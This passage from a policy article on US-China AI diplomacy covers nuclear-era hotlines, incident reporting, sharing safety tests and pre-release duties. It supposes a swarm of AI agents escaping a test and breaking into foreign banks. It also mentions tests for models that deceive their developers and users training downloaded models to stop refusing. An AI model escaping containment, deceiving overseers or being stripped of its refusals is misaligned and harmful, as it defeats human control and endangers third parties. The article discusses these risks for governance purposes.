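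China also has an interest in catching up before it accepts limits. Xin Qiang, an expert on the United States at Fudan University, told the *Global Times* that governments should not use AI rules to "lock in existing technological advantages" (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). The Soviet Union reasoned the same way about atomic weapons. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control and give up its bombs, but only once an inspection system was working. The Soviet Union would have had to stop its own project while the Americans still had a monopoly. It refused, tested a bomb in 1949 and agreed to limit its long-range missiles only in 1972, when it had roughly caught up.

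Bessent believes the opposite, that the Chinese are willing to discuss guardrails because America is ahead. A lead may well persuade a rival to negotiate, but the history of atomic weapons suggests that the rival will not agree to limits that keep it behind. If so, the tighter chip controls of November 2026 made a joint slowdown less likely, at least for now. But the gap in AI is much narrower than the atomic gap was in 1946, and China does not appear to be pursuing AGI as national policy, so Beijing might object less to a limit on the most powerful models than Stalin did to going without a bomb.

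### What rivals can share without trust

Governments that distrust each other have often agreed to exchange warnings. Washington and Moscow did not need equal arsenals to set up their hotline in 1963, when the United States had several times as many long-range missiles. In 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, each used the hotline to explain what its warships in the Mediterranean were doing. In 1971 they promised to tell each other about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. These arrangements survived mutual suspicion because each government wanted the other to know that it was not attacking.

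A similar danger exists with AI. Suppose a swarm of American AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Chinese banks. Beijing might take this for an attack by the US government and retaliate. A quick call from the Americans could prevent that, especially if they also explained how to shut the agents out. The Chinese could test this advice even if they doubted that the break-in was an accident. A government could still use such calls to pass off real attacks as accidents, but the excuse would become less convincing each time.

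The channel also needs somebody to answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government has said publicly who will staff the AI channel or what will happen after an alert. In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (2026), Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue that the two governments need to get used to talking before a crisis. Regular calls about minor incidents would be one way to do that.

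A government can tell others only about incidents it knows of. No federal AI law requires companies to report incidents like the Medicare breach to the federal government, so the American side of the channel may depend on voluntary reports. Even Australia, an American ally, learned of that breach months late. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could go first in building trust with China while federal cooperation moved slowly.

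Sharing safety methods is more complicated. A test that shows whether a model deceives its developers would help China make its models safer without making them much more powerful, and the United States would benefit if Chinese companies used it. But a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army, and a test for knowledge of biological weapons might contain dangerous information. The two governments would need to decide case by case what to share, much as the United States did when it told the Soviet Union about locks for nuclear weapons.

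Talks can be useful even when they produce no agreement. Former American officials told Chow that discussing safety gives the United States insight into China's advances and weaknesses. Chinese officials presumably learn something about America too, which may be one reason both governments continue to hold talks.

Abiri writes in Caixin that the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because incident reports help only after something has gone wrong. Such duties would be easier to check than limits on research, because outsiders can test a released model. CAISI already tests Chinese models, and Chinese researchers could test American ones. Each government could, for example, require its companies to keep their models from helping people build biological weapons, and the other could check by asking the models for such help.

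This would require more of China, because its leading companies publish so many of their models. Users can often train a downloaded model to stop refusing requests, so a company that publishes its models would have to keep the dangerous knowledge out of them or stop publishing the most capable ones. Beijing would probably want something in return, such as looser controls on chipmaking equipment, but Washington sees those controls as one of the main protections for its lead.
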